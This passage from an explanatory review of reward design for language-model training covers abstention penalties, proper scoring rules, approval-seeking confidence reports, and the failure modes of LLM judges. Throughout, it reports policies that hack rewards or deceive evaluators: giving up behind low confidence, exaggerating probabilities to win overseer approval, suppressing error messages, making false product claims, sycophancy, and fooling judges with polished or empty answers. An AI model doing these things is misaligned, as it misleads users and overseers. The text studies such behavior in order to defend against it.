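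q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t) = (q − t) / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive when the policy's confidence q is above the threshold t and negative when q is below it. To make the policy abstain below 50% confidence, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be 1 point. It has to be 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 points for 90%.

The calculation assumes that the grader knows which answers are right. A judge's errors shift the threshold, as they did for Yue and Vance's payments in the first section. Answering then pays when

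q > (t − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

That section's judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. With this judge, an intended threshold of 90% becomes 100%, so the policy never gains by answering. This is because the judge rejects one right answer in ten, and each rejection loses the policy 9 points. If training raises the share of wrong answers the judge accepts to 60%, an intended threshold of 75% drops to 50%.

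### Training a policy to abstain

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and used an LLM judge to decide which answers were right. The reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% confident. Yue and Vance's rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining are the same on a different scale, and GRPO's advantages are identical. *TruthRL* also tried other rewards for abstaining, which change this threshold. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1-8B with retrieved documents in its prompt, as percentages of all questions.

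| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| −1, as for a wrong answer | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

When abstaining received the same penalty as a wrong answer, the policy almost stopped abstaining. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0 halved the number of wrong answers and lost fewer than 4 right answers per hundred questions.

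With GRPO, a model learns which questions to abstain on without anyone labelling them. The average reward in a group of eight responses is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by eight. An abstention earns 0, so it beats the average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. Wei and colleagues also tried labelling a question as unknown if the untrained model had failed it in all 256 attempts, and rewarding abstention on those questions. This made the results slightly worse. They attribute this to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

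Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. But they score every policy by subtracting its wrong answers from its right ones, which is the same reward they used to train the policy they favor. For a user who values "I don't know" half as much as a right answer, the policy in the last row of the table scores higher, at about 52 points to 49.

Abstention also reduced the number of right answers more on harder questions. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions that were not in the training data, the policy that never abstained got 26% right and 74% wrong, while the policy with the neutral reward got 15% right and 16% wrong.

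In one run, Wei and colleagues replaced the LLM judge with a simple rule-based checker. The policy then abstained on about 96% of questions, got nearly 4% wrong and almost none right. This may be because the checker rejected too many right answers, as a strict text match can easily do when the wording is unexpected. By the formula above, with a threshold of 50%, if the checker accepts fewer than half of the right answers, even a policy that is certain of its answer scores better on average by abstaining.

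### Paying for a stated probability

A single threshold doesn't suit every user. Wu and colleagues tried to train one policy for all of them by putting a random threshold t in each prompt and subtracting t / (1 − t) from the reward for a wrong answer. This failed. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was, and it abstained too much even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

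The alternative is to have the policy state a probability with every answer and let each user decide whether it is high enough. The reward then has to make the true probability the best one to state. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, does this. If the policy states probability p, and v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is (p − v)². A policy that believes its answer is right with probability q expects a penalty of

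q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The choice of p affects only the first term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so reporting p = q is the only way to minimize the expected penalty. A policy that is 70% sure has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 90%, and 0.30 if it reports 100%. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules, and the linear adjustment in PPO-C is not one of them.

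*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Mehul Damani and colleagues, combines the Brier penalty with the usual reward for being right:

reward = v − (p − v)²

An honest policy receives an average reward of q − q(1 − q), or q², so it also gains by making its answers better. Wu and colleagues derive the same combined reward from the abstention scheme. They rescale the scheme's rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which leaves the threshold at t. They then assume that the policy answers whenever p is at least t, and average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The average is p + (p − p²), or 2p − p², for a right answer and −p + (p − p²), or −p², for a wrong one. The combined reward gives the same values. Stating a probability p is therefore like committing in advance to answer every user whose threshold is at most p and to abstain for the rest.

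In their experiments, this reward worked much better than the random thresholds. The training was in mathematics, and BeyondAIME is a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. For BeyondAIME, the table compares the trained model with one that had the ordinary reward for right answers. SimpleQA tests knowledge of obscure facts, which neither model had trained on, and for SimpleQA the table compares the trained model with the original model.

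| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | right answers only | 36.1% | 56.0 | 0.79 |
| | with Brier penalty | 39.5% | 17.7 | 0.90 |
| SimpleQA | none (original model) | 6.2% | 82.1 | 0.56 |
| | with Brier penalty | 5.8% | 45.9 | 0.70 |

AUROC rose on both tests, so the policy became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Leng and colleagues' PPO remedies mostly failed to achieve this. Calibration, which Wu and colleagues describe as a skill that carries over to new subjects, did so only in part. A policy that is right 6% of the time and has a calibration error of 46 points still greatly overstates its confidence.

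This information can also come from the critic, a second network that the PPO algorithm trains to predict the reward, instead of from stated confidence. Wu and colleagues read the critic's prediction at the end of each answer. On BeyondAIME, they found a calibration error of 6 points and an AUROC of 0.88, but on SimpleQA the calibration error was 67 points.

A long report needs a probability for each claim, but the outcome may show only whether the final result was right. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of combining the probabilities for a solution's steps into one they could score. Multiplying them can hide overconfidence. Ten steps at 80% each give 11% for the whole solution, which looks like a good forecast if the solution is wrong, even though 80% may have been too high for every step. Taking the lowest probability instead makes the policy identify the weakest step. This gave better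 results for individual steps (an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.74, with GPT-5 judging which steps were right).

All of this still requires a reliable verdict. If v comes from a judge, the Brier score rewards the policy for predicting the judge's verdict. With the judge from the first section, a policy whose answer is 50% likely to be right maximizes its expected reward by stating 60%, because that is the chance that the judge accepts the answer. Once training has raised the false-positive rate to 60%, the policy should also state 60% for an answer that is certainly wrong if it is to maximize that reward.

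### When the reward favours wrong answers

The term q(1 − q) in the expected Brier penalty doesn't depend on the stated probability, but the policy can change it by changing its answer. The term is largest when q is 50% and zero when the answer is certain to be wrong. A policy that writes gibberish and states a probability of 0 therefore gets a perfect Brier score.

The reward for being right has to outweigh this incentive. Suppose a developer doubles the calibration penalty, making the reward v − 2(p − v)². An honest policy now earns an average of q − 2q(1 − q), or q(2q − 1), which is negative for every q between 0 and 50%. If the policy is 30% sure of its best answer, giving that answer with 30% confidence earns −0.12 on average, while writing "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns 0.

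*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence reward hacking" for cases where a policy learns to give a wrong answer and accurately report that it is wrong. A developer who looked only at calibration would see an improvement.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with several rewards. The table gives the model's accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified, which asks it to answer questions from documents after the researchers removed two at random. The log score is another proper scoring rule, with a penalty of −ln(p) for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one.

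| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The doubled penalty reduced the number of right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model gives up on the questions it is least likely to get right. The log penalty reduced accuracy more, since it makes giving up worthwhile below 65% confidence, compared with 50% for the doubled penalty. On DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, both rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. When the reward was only a Brier or log penalty, with nothing added for right answers, accuracy was close to zero on all four datasets.

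But the hacking did not always appear where the theory allowed it. On BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, the doubled Brier penalty left accuracy almost unchanged, even on hard problems that the model solved only 32% of the time. Training can reinforce giving up only after the model happens to do it, and Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when this happens.

Whether a policy can exploit a scoring rule depends on the size of the penalty compared with the reward for being right, and the general result in *Beyond Binary Rewards* states its condition in those terms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* instead attributes the log score's danger to its unbounded penalty for confident errors, and says the Brier score prevents the exploit because its penalty is bounded. The doubled Brier penalty is also bounded, but the policy exploited it anyway.

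Tan and colleagues give a simple way to check a proper reward before training, which is to compare what a right answer and a wrong answer receive when the policy states a confidence close to zero. If the right answer receives less, the reward is open to hacking. The ordinary combined reward gives 0 for both, so it passes. With the doubled penalty, a right answer gets −1 and a wrong one gets 0, so it fails.

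### When the stated probability also wins approval

An agent may state how likely an action is to succeed in order to get permission to carry it out. Its report then affects its reward in two ways, through the score for accuracy and through the decision on whether to allow the action. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses this case. A false probability lowers the agent's expected score, so lying carries a penalty that it doesn't in cheap talk.

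Suppose the overseer gains 2 if an action it approves succeeds and loses 3 if the action fails. It breaks even at a success probability of 0.6, so it does best by approving every action above that probability and none below it. The agent knows the true probability p and reports r. Under the Brier score, misreporting reduces the agent's expected reward by (r − p)², and the agent values approval at 0.04 in the same units.

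If the overseer approves every report of 0.6 or more, an agent with p = 0.5 reports 0.6. The false report lowers its reward by 0.01, but the approval adds 0.04. Every agent with p between 0.4 and 0.6 gains by doing this, so the overseer approves many actions that it should refuse.

The solution is to set the threshold at 0.8. An agent will exaggerate by at most √0.04, or 0.2, so an agent at exactly 0.6 is then indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

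| True probability | Cost of reporting 0.8 | Best report | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 | no |
| 0.58 | 0.048 | 0.58 | no |
| 0.65 | 0.023 | 0.80 | yes |
| 0.75 | 0.003 | 0.80 | yes |
| 0.90 | – | 0.90 | yes |

Agents between 0.6 and 0.8 all report 0.8, and the overseer still approves exactly the right actions. Unlike the discounts in the previous section, the bar doesn't depend on how many agents are good or bad. The overseer only needs to know its own break-even point, the scoring rule and what approval is worth to the agent.

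Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no approval rule can both sort agents perfectly and keep their reports truthful. Under the Brier score, exaggeration is easy to undo if the chance of approval rises linearly with the report. If the overseer approves a report of r with probability r, every agent adds 0.02 (unless that would push the report above 1), and any reader can subtract it. But the overseer then approves about half of the actions that are 50% likely to succeed, when it should approve none of them. Perfect sorting requires a steep rise, but not a sudden jump. In the example, the chance of approval can climb steadily from zero at a report of 0.7 to one at 0.8.

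The exaggeration does no harm if the report is used only to decide on approval. But if a doctor later reads a stated 80% as a patient's risk, the true risk could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Detecting the exaggeration from outcomes is slow. The number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration's size, so halving the exaggeration quadruples the number of cases.

To set the bar correctly, the overseer also needs an accurate estimate of what approval is worth to the agents. If it is worth 0.09, agents exaggerate by up to 0.3, and a bar at 0.8 lets through everyone above 0.5. If it is worth more than 0.16, even a bar at 100% is too low, because an agent at 0.6 gives up only 0.16 by claiming certainty. The overseer can still keep out agents below 0.6 by approving only some claims of certainty, chosen at random. If approval is worth 0.32, it would approve half of them.

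A developer who controls the agent's reward has two other options. The first is to give accuracy more weight. If that makes approval worth 0.01 instead of 0.04, the bar drops to 0.7 and no agent exaggerates by more than 0.1. The second is to subtract the value of approval from the reward whenever the overseer approves. The agent then gains nothing from approval, so telling the truth is again its best strategy.

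### Ratings before and after the result

A scoring rule needs an outcome, but people usually rate an assistant before they know how its advice turned out. In 2024, Leon Lang and colleagues showed in theory that a policy can learn to deceive evaluators who see only part of what it does. They call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy makes its work look better to the evaluator than it is. Suppose an agent's installations succeed half of the time, and the evaluator sees only a log. If failures leave error messages, the agent earns a good rating for half of its attempts. If the agent suppresses the messages and the evaluator takes a clean log as a sign of success, the agent earns a good rating every time, even though half of its installations still fail.

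Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when the rating comes after the result. In their simulated shop, a chatbot advises a customer on three products, such as televisions. Only the chatbot sees a table of the products' features. The customer needs one feature, asks about it, and then buys one of the products or nothing. Buying a product without the feature scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable product scores up to 1, depending on how close its price is to that of the cheapest suitable one.

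A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared pairs of conversations to produce the training data. In one condition it chose the better conversation immediately after the purchase decision, and in the other it was first told whether the product had the required feature. Liang and colleagues call the second method hindsight simulation, because a model supplies the outcome and no real person has to make a bad purchase. They then fitted a reward model to each set of choices and used it to train Llama-2-7B with PPO.

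| Rating in training | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average true benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings got nearly perfect ratings while most of its customers bought the wrong thing. In one example, it said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of them had it.

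The method works because what the chatbot says can change the customer's expectations and choice, but not the features of the product. A false promise therefore raises an immediate rating and lowers a later one. The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate, because their errors don't depend on what the chatbot said. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot model itself to simulate the outcomes, the true benefit was still positive, at 0.12.

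Two hundred people then used chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, trained in the same two ways but with direct preference optimization. They rated each conversation from 1 to 5, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and then rated the conversation again.

| | Trained on ratings before the outcome | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
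| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same first ratings. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, these first ratings did not correlate significantly with how much the customer had benefited. A developer could not have identified the misleading conversations from these ratings, however many they collected.

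The shop is an easy case because the relevant fact was in a table. A simulator that has no information on whether a treatment works can't supply the outcome of taking it. Customers who bought nothing also received no further information, so a chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase would not have been caught. This kind of hindsight may therefore favour excessive caution.

### Checking only some answers

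Checking the truth of every answer takes a lot of work, so a user or an automated judge may check only some of them, and the surprising ones are an obvious choice. Cheng and Reshidi (2026) model this mathematically in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*. They conclude that no pattern of checking makes truthful answers optimal, but this result depends on the speaker's goal.

In the model, a company advertises an AI that is very precise on some tasks, and a user asks the AI for an estimate on another topic. The AI may be less precise on that topic, but the user doesn't know whether it is. The company wants the user to believe that the AI is as precise there as advertised. The company isn't rewarded for agreement, for accuracy itself, or for avoiding a check.

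The less precise AI has an incentive to exaggerate. A good estimate combines new evidence with what people already believed, and it should stay closer to that belief when the evidence is weaker. An honest but imprecise AI therefore gives more cautious answers, closer to what the user expected, than a precise one does. To look precise, the weaker AI has to give bolder answers than its evidence justifies.

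Cheng and Reshidi illustrate this with an advertised AI that gives its evidence 97% of the weight and an actual AI that gives it 30%. Suppose the user expects a figure of 100 and the actual AI's best estimate is 110. The formula for the best policy gives these reports:

| Share of answers checked | Best report |
|---|---|
| None | 118.0 |
| A quarter | 111.9 |
| All | 110.6 |

Checking at a constant rate reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. When the AI exaggerates slightly, its apparent precision rises in proportion to the exaggeration, while the extra error that a check reveals rises only with the square of the exaggeration. A small enough exaggeration therefore always benefits the AI.

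If the user checks surprising answers more often, the weaker AI has an incentive to be sycophantic, even without any reward for agreeing. A check hurts this AI even when it is honest, because its estimates tend to be further from the truth than those of the advertised one. It can avoid some checks by moving its answers towards what the user expects. In the same example, Cheng and Reshidi let the checking rate rise from zero for an answer that matches the user's view to a quarter for very surprising answers. The AI then moved about 85% of its estimates towards the user's view and exaggerated the rest.

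The model predicts that sycophancy varies by topic. When the AI is nearly as good as advertised on a topic, or knows almost nothing about it, the AI exaggerates instead of being sycophantic. Sycophancy is most common when the advertised precision is very high, because a check then exposes even a modest weakness. Cheng and Reshidi offer no experiments to test these predictions.

The result assumes that answers are estimates on a continuous scale with normally distributed errors, and that a check reveals the exact truth. It also assumes that the company chooses how its AI reports before seeing any question, that the user knows this policy and draws correct conclusions from it, and that the user's pattern of checking is fixed in advance. The kind of question matters too. In an older model by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, where only two answers are possible, a source that wants to look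 well informed leans towards the user's view even without selective checking.

But the most important assumption is that the speaker wants to look as reliable as advertised. A policy rewarded by the Brier score aims instead to minimize its expected penalty, and random checks work well for such a policy. If the developer checks a random tenth of the answers and applies the penalty only to those, every expected penalty shrinks to a tenth of its size, and the policy still minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its honest probability.

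Selective checks distort this reward. Suppose the developer checks every answer with a stated confidence of 90% or more, and one in ten of the others. If a policy is 95% confident and reports that, its expected penalty is 0.048. If it reports 89% instead, the average penalty on a checked answer rises to 0.051, but the developer checks only a tenth of such answers, so the expected penalty falls to 0.005. The developer can correct this by dividing each penalty by the probability of the check, which here means multiplying it by ten for answers below 90%. The expected penalties are then 0.048 for reporting 95% and 0.051 for reporting 89%, so reporting the actual confidence again gives the lower penalty. This works only if every answer has some chance of being checked, including unsurprising ones.

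## Judges that reach their own answer before using the candidate's

Penalties for wrong answers and scoring rules for stated confidence both require a verdict on whether an answer is right. Without an answer key, a developer can get this verdict from a judge that can solve the problem itself. But a judge that is shown an answer tends to assess whether that answer looks right instead of solving the problem.

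Psychologists call this kind of influence anchoring. In a classic experiment described in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. They estimated 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. The paper also tested judges that could see an earlier score for the text. It tried step-by-step reasoning and an explicit warning with only one combination of model and task, and neither reduced the effect.

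Most judges anchor on the candidate, the answer they have to evaluate. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models answer questions and then judge other models' answers to the same questions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60% (F1) at judging wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly. Averaged over all tasks, every judge marked too many answers as correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points.

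### From scoring to solving

Zhou compared four ways of using Qwen3-4B as a judge on school mathematics. The candidates came from the self-play run, in which the policy had learned to write wrong answers that its judge accepted.

1. *Score the shown answer.* The judge reads the question and the candidate and returns a score.
2. *Recompute, then score.* The judge reads both, with an instruction to solve the problem itself and reject the candidate if unsure. It is still free to give any score.
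3. *Commit first, then compare.* The judge has both in its prompt but must write down its own answer before making any comparison. The candidate passes only if the two answers match.
4. *Solve blind.* The judge sees only the question and answers it. Again, the candidate passes only if it matches.

The judge accepted 91% of wrong answers when it scored them directly, 71.9% when it recomputed the answer, 1.2% when it committed to its own answer first, and 1.0% when it solved the problem without seeing the candidate's answer. With that last method, it also accepted 97% of right answers. The 71.9% and 1.2% figures come from a subset of 128 questions. The policy got roughly 90 of these wrong, so 1.2% is about one answer. A Llama judge improved almost as much. It accepted right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones when it scored them directly, and 91 points more often when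 it committed to its own answer first.

Zhou attributes the improvement to independence from the candidate, but the procedures also differ in other ways. Committing first comes with a stricter acceptance rule, whereas a judge that recomputes correctly can still give a wrong answer a high score. The amount of reasoning may also matter, since the ordinary judge's reply was limited to 256 tokens, while the blind solver in a later experiment had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning mode on. The results show that the whole procedure works, but not how much each part contributes.

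With either of the last two procedures, the judge compares only final answers, so the policy can't gain from a confident tone or an invented citation. Admitting ignorance also becomes worthwhile again. Under Yue and Vance's reward scheme, where "I don't know" earns 0.5, the blind solver's error rates mean that answering earns more than abstaining only when the policy's chance of being right is above (0.5 − 0.01) / (0.97 − 0.01), or 51%, almost the same as with a perfect answer key. With the recompute prompt, a wrong answer earns 0.72 on average, so abstaining never earns more than answering.

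Developers don't seem to use the method much. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined the default judge settings in eight popular evaluation frameworks. Of the 24 settings for tasks with objective answers, none made the judge commit first, and nine used the recompute prompt. All nine descend from one template, which Gozel traced through a copied typing error. (Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.)

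### The answer-first judge as a training reward

Zhou then repeated the self-play training with the blind solver's verdict as the reward. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge had ended up accepting 89% of wrong answers to the same questions. The new reward prevented the exploit but left the policy's accuracy in mathematics about the same.

The method also worked with Gemma-3-12B as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the blind solver. The judge's acceptance rate matched the policy's accuracy to within one answer in all three runs. However, only two of the three corresponding runs with an ordinary judge had shown an exploit to prevent. Testing both procedures on the same text gives a better comparison. Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers from the two exploited runs when it scored them directly, but at most 1% when it solved the questions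 blind.

### A limit on false positives

Suppose a judge accepts a candidate only if it matches the judge's own answer. If the candidate is wrong and the judge accepts it, the judge's answer must be wrong too. The judge therefore can't accept wrong candidates more often than it gets those questions wrong:

FPR ≤ 1 − c

Here c is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong, which may be harder than average. Independence allows a developer to measure c in advance, because a judge that reaches its answer without using the candidate's makes as many errors as it does when it works alone. An anchored judge may instead copy the candidate's mistake into its own answer.

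Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems alone, so if it worked independently when grading, it should accept at most 7 of every 100 wrong answers. With the recompute prompt, it accepted about 72. At least 65 of those can't be explained by independent solving, so the judge either let the candidate's answer influence its solution or approved answers that didn't match its own. Developers can run this test on any judge that is supposed to solve problems before scoring answers. The test requires questions with known answers, and it detects only strong anchoring, because an anchored judge can still stay below its limit.

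The actual rate is usually well below the limit, because a wrong judge and a wrong policy must also make the same mistake. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, calculate it for questions with k possible answers when the judge's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones:

FPR = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

With four options and a judge that is right 70% of the time, this gives 10%, compared with a limit of 30%. When answers can be any number, two unrelated errors rarely match, which helps explain why Zhou's judge accepted about 1% rather than 7%. But models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. If the judge reaches the same wrong answer as the policy more often than it reaches the right one, it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

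Chen and colleagues apply this formula to every judge that has no reference answer, assuming that such a judge must in effect solve the question itself. Zhou's results contradict that assumption for ordinary scoring, since a judge that could solve 93% of the problems still accepted most wrong answers. The formula better describes judges that answer the question themselves before scoring the candidate's answer.

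### When the judge's own answer is wrong

An answer-first judge accepts a correct answer only if it reaches the same one itself. If it can solve 60% of the questions, it rejects about 40% of correct answers, so a policy that is better than the judge loses reward on questions that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. The policy earns the most reward by giving the answer the judge would give, even when that answer is wrong.

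Gozel shows how this can go wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 solutions to each of several small programming tasks, in rounds of eight. The two best solutions became the starting point for the next round. Half of each solution's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel then ran hidden tests to count the solutions that scored at least 0.8 but were wrong.

| Task | Ordinary judge: run 1 | run 2 | Commit-first judge: run 1 | run 2 |
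|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading durations | 37 | 41 | 50 | 75 |

On the first task, the programs merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge found the faulty line, described what the line did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. Having the judge commit to its own answer first removed the problem. On the second task, the judge's own program accepted badly formed durations, and committing first made things worse. In one of the two runs, the final solutions passed 66.7% of the hidden tests, the same as the judge's program, while their average score from the judge was 0.99.

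Gozel suggests testing the judge on the task beforehand, which cost only a few pence per judge. In three attempts at each task, Opus 4.8 solved the interval task once and never solved the duration task. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time, and as an ordinary judge it was fooled by only 4 of 96 solutions, so the stronger model is not always the better judge. But the test is less predictive than Gozel implies. Given one success in three, you wouldn't expect committing first to work perfectly in both runs. It did, but that may be because the judge happened to commit to a correct program.

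The effect also depends on the judge's ability in larger samples. In Zhou's experiment with 16 programs per problem, committing to its own answer first reduced the gap between an 8-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate from 38 points to 23. The gap rose from 59 points to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which got most of the problems wrong. Lin and colleagues gave judges their own earlier answers as references, adapting a prompt from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that compares an answer with a supplied reference. On MMLU-Pro, this beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that could answer more than about half of the questions correctly, a threshold they expect to vary between datasets.

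Published benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether a judge is able enough to reach correct answers itself. Chen and colleagues found that a Claude Sonnet model scored 84% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when they counted only the questions it finished, but 63% when they counted unfinished questions as failures. It scored 55% on similar questions that were less widely published.

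A judge that is stronger than the policy can sometimes do well without reaching its own answer before it sees the candidates'. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) had small models answer each question four times. When the answers disagreed, a checker examined the reasoning behind each one. Using a stronger model as the checker raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.9 points over a majority vote on three sets of problems, while having the small models check their own answers lowered it by 2.2 to 3.3 points. But nobody had trained the small models to persuade the checker, so the result doesn't show that a strong judge can skip answering first when its judgments are used to train the policy.

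### Why adding more judges doesn't solve the problem

Another common defence is to use a panel of judges and accept an answer only if most or all of them approve. This works well if the judges make unrelated errors. Zhou proves that it fails if they all respond to how plausible an answer looks.

Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer, and let qᵢ(s) be the chance that judge i accepts it. Suppose that for every judge this chance rises, or at least never falls, as s increases. The panel may require one vote, a majority or unanimity. All of these rules are monotone, meaning that an extra vote to accept never changes the panel's verdict to a rejection. More plausible wrong answers get more votes, so under any monotone rule the panel's chance of accepting them can't fall either. If the judges' votes are otherwise independent, this chance is at least the product of the individual ones:

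panel acceptance ≥ q₁(s) × q₂(s) × … × qₙ(s)

As every qᵢ(s) approaches 1, so does the panel's acceptance rate, even if the rule is unanimity.

Suppose three judges each accept 30% of clumsy wrong answers and 90% of polished ones. A panel that requires all three to accept an answer will pass 0.3³, or 3%, of the clumsy answers and 0.9³, or 73%, of the polished ones. If the policy writes equal numbers of each, the panel accepts 38% of them overall. Three judges with the same average rate of 60% but unrelated errors would accept 22%. Once training makes every wrong answer polished, the panel accepts 73%.

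A unanimous panel of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges from the self-play experiment still accepted 55% of the exploited wrong answers in the run with the lowest rate (the average over three runs was 65%). If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 47% in that run, so only 8 points came from shared errors and the rest from each judge's own leniency. When the panel's verdict was used as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

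The proof doesn't cover a panel that includes an answer-first judge, because that judge's chance of accepting a wrong answer doesn't rise with plausibility.

Shared errors also weaken panels when nobody is trying to fool them. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

separate judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. For GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4. These models were right 91–93% of the time, but they all erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Combining six frontier models with five small ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. Its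 majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models alone (91.5% compared with 93.3%), so independence is no substitute for ability.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even methods given the correct labels closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree and treated the majority answer of 100 annotators as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

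### Training a judge on empty answers

A judge doesn't have to solve a problem to see that an answer contains no solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that began writing only short opening phrases during training, which the judge accepted even though it had the reference answer. The weakness was widespread among other judges. Some large open models accepted 60–90% of certain nearly empty answers, and having the judge reason step by step or take a majority vote did not reliably help.

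To remedy this, the researchers trained two Qwen judges on such cases. They took 20,000 questions, had a model write a solution to each, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it as wrong. They then fine-tuned the judges on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. Both judges then rejected nearly all of the empty answers in the tests, although none of the test phrases had been in the training data. The larger judge still accepted some kinds of empty answer about 5% of the time on one set of open questions. The smaller judge still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

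Later work extends this to claims of success without evidence. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a policy learned during training to add statements that its answer met every requirement. The paper reports that fine-tuning the judge and adding two criteria to each task to check for such statements solved the problem in its experiments. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a trained judge with checks by ordinary code. Removing the code checks barely changed accuracy on normal answers, but the share of answers with no final result that the judge accepted rose from 11.5% to 15.1%.

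This kind of training works best on faults visible in the text, but a judge can't recognise the errors in Zhou's exploited answers without doing the arithmetic.

### Tasks with no single answer to match

Two good essays on the same question may not share a sentence, so a judge that wrote its own essay and required a match would reject nearly everything. The same is true of most advice and long projects. For these tasks, a judge has to commit beforehand to something other than an answer.

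When the candidate's answer is a computer program, the judge can commit to a test. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a judge writes and runs its own tests on a program. If it concludes that the program gives wrong results, it must submit code that generates an input on which the program fails. A separate system then runs the program on that input and compares the output with that of a reference solution. Brown and colleagues found that tool-using judges can defer to a confident note, but such a note can't make a working program fail this check. However, the judge must submit evidence only when it rejects a program, so a lazy or credulous judge can still approve bad work.

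For essays and advice, the judge can use criteria set in advance. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) set the criteria from the user's prompt before the judge saw any answer. They tested this on RubricBench, a set of answer pairs in which the more attractive answer is often the worse one. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people on 55% of pairs when it judged directly, 59% when it first wrote its own criteria, and 83% when it used criteria written by people. Setting criteria first therefore helps little if the judge writes vague ones, such as "clear" or "complete".

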